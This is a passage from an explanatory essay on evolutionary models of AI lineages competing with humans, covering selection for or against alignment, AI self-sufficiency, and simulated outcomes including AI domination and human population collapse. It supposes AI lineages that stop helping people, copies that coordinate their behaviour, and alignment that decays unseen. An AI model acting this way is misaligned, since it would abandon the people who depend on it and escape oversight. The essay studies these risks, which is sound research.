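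This protection is weaker than it sounds. The model treats populations as continuous quantities, so humans could recover from a population of a tenth of a person. A real population reduced to scattered bands might die out before the next shock could help it recover. The proposition also protects only as many people as the repairs require. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AI systems going. If ten million were enough, humanity could shrink to an 800th of its present size before AI ran short of help. Cotra adds that if AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a few willing helpers or coerced workers could be enough.

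In another respect, the model understates how much AI depends on humans. In this part of the paper, human numbers affect AI only after a shock. In normal generations, AI instances multiply at the same rate even if hardly anyone is left to make chips or run power stations. Today, a large fall in human numbers would slow AI growth long before anything failed.

Nobody knows how long this dependence will last. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, meaning they could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. That would require a machine economy that runs without human labour. Timothy B. Lee of the publication Understanding AI puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He points out that today's robots wear out quickly and that much of the chip industry's knowledge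 is not written down. He thinks that if all the industry's workers disappeared, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable.

Selection could push AI towards self-sufficiency. In a variant of the model, AI lineages can spend resources on helping people or on their own repair systems. With the example's numbers and perfectly targeted help, an instance that spends 10% of its resources on people gains one extra survivor after a shock. If spending the same 10% on repair systems gained even slightly more than one, selection would favour lineages that stopped helping people altogether.

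For AI that can repair itself, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations, all starting from the same state, with the aligned share below the required level. In these simulations, a larger human population can do more repairs, which encourages alignment and, in turn, further human growth. The aligned share rose above the required level within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. Early shocks helped because they held AI numbers back while the human population grew. One successful run had five shocks in the first human generation, while a run that ended badly had one.

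### Fast reproduction, slow replacement

Most of these results assume that every instance already has the aligned share that selection favours. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao work out how long selection takes to get there. If a favoured type starts with z instances for every instance of a rival, the expected time to draw level is at least

ln(1 ÷ z) ÷ edge,

which is the replacement law with a final ratio of one to one and the edge measured per AI generation. The average can be longer than this because growth comes in steps.

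In the example where a lineage restores one instance in five, the favoured type grows by about 38% per AI generation and a wholly self-directed type by 36%. The favoured type's edge is only 1.7% per AI generation. If it began with one instance for every 1,000 of its rival, it would need at least 409 AI generations, or about 200 years, to catch up. Doubling m, the number of successors each instance leaves, would not shorten this time, because m cancels out of the ratio, just as the shared birth rate does in Flores's model. Only shorter AI generations or a larger edge would reduce the time.

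A rival that grows almost as fast as the favoured type can last much longer. A type with an aligned share of 20%, for example, grows only 0.14% more slowly per AI generation. If it starts out ten times as common as the favoured type, it stays more common for at least 1,600 AI generations, or 32 human generations. During that time the average aligned share stays below 30%, and at maximum exposure the human population falls by about 90% before selection reaches a mixture that humans could survive.

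Slow selection can also make a coming decline hard to see. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations in which rewards and penalties had made aligned behaviour common, then removed both. Over the next human generation, the aligned share still averaged at least 87% in all three settings they tried, although selection was moving it towards 48%, 38% and 20%. The median time to come within five percentage points of those values was 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. If an AI generation lasts six months, that is 300 to 1,100 years. In the setting that ended at 20%, humans needed an aligned share of about 33%, so they would have seemed safe at first, while the share was still high.

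If the same contests ran on hourly copying cycles, with the same edge per cycle, they would take 25 to 92 days. When human help comes only after shocks, the favoured share cannot exceed p/c, and Lo and Zhao point out that this ceiling also depends on the length of a cycle. In the example it is 50%. If instances had to pay for their places every hour and still spent a tenth of their income on people, a much smaller fraction of cycles would include a shock, and the ceiling would drop to about 0.01%. Selection among copies could then remove almost all alignment within months, unless people rewarded it in normal times too.

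Behaviour can change faster than selection alone would allow. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares selection with two other processes. Selection can take arbitrarily long if the best type is rare at the start, but systems that learn and pass on what they have learned do not have to wait for it to spread. Systems that also generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster still, provided they learn well enough. At best, the gain from testing n variants grows roughly as 2 × ln n, so going from 10 variants to 10,000 only quadruples it. If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, testing more variants only produces that behaviour sooner.

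A developer can also retrain a model and replace every copy within one AI generation. The waits of several centuries therefore apply to fixed types that compete only through their numbers, and are not a forecast of how quickly AI will change.

### How much rests on the parameters

Lo and Zhao did not estimate their parameters from data. For instance, they had to guess how often shocks occur, because there is no record of the kind the model requires. They drew 400,000 random combinations of values from illustrative ranges, and the favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of them.

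The 2.4% figure depends on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so it should not be read as the chance that humans survive. When they moved four of the ranges in humans' favour, it rose to 99.7%. The exercise also assumes that AI cannot repair itself, in which case the human population can avoid shrinking to zero even if the aligned share is too low (Proposition 5). But if AI lineages could restore a tenth as many instances as people could, selection would favour no alignment at all in 95% of the draws.

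Rewards in normal times raised the share of successful draws from 2.4% to 36.4% when people gave the instances they favoured a bonus worth 20% of normal output. If well-targeted rewards fully make up for what instances lose by behaving in an aligned way, selection favours full alignment however rare shocks are. This is probably the most practical result in the paper, because people can reward good behaviour without waiting for a shock.

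Lo and Zhao also assume that instances of a lineage choose their actions independently, so some can be aligned while others are self-directed. But copies of one model may well act alike, as most established members of the July 2026 agent group did. Lo and Zhao therefore also consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances of a lineage do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example, it switches from full alignment to none when a lineage can restore about 16% of its instances by itself. If the lineage can restore one in ten, the favoured share of aligned instances rises from 40.5% to 100%, and if it can restore one in five, the share falls from 31% to zero. With this coordination, the narrow survival in the second row of the table becomes a steady decline.

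### Partnership and merger

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also models humans and AI as populations that can benefit each other. The simulations track average human viability, the level of AI development, the strength of governance and the amount of conflict. Chakraborty ran them from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance, of which about 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. AI domination mostly followed from a high initial level of AI development. With standard starting values, removing governance lowered an index of coexistence from 0.99 to 0.32, and excessive governance lowered it almost as far, to 0.35.

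These percentages are shares of a grid of starting points, and Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of a stylised model rather than measurements of real societies. Chakraborty's model assumes mutual benefit from the start, whereas Lo and Zhao ask whether AI lineages that help people would survive competition from those that don't. Starting conditions matter less in Lo and Zhao's Proposition 4, where the favoured share alone determines whether humans survive.

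*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) considers a much closer relationship, in which selection would act on humans and AI together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues that children would have to inherit the partnership, for example through algorithms copied from their parents' devices to their own.

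If an AI lineage could reproduce only in this way, it would reproduce at the human pace, so M would be 1 and AI could not outgrow the families that carried it. One partner could still lose its independence in such a merger. The microbe that became the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies it with energy, can no longer live outside the cell. Today's AI systems are also far from such a partnership, since one model serves millions of unrelated people and its owner can start more copies whether or not any of those people have children.
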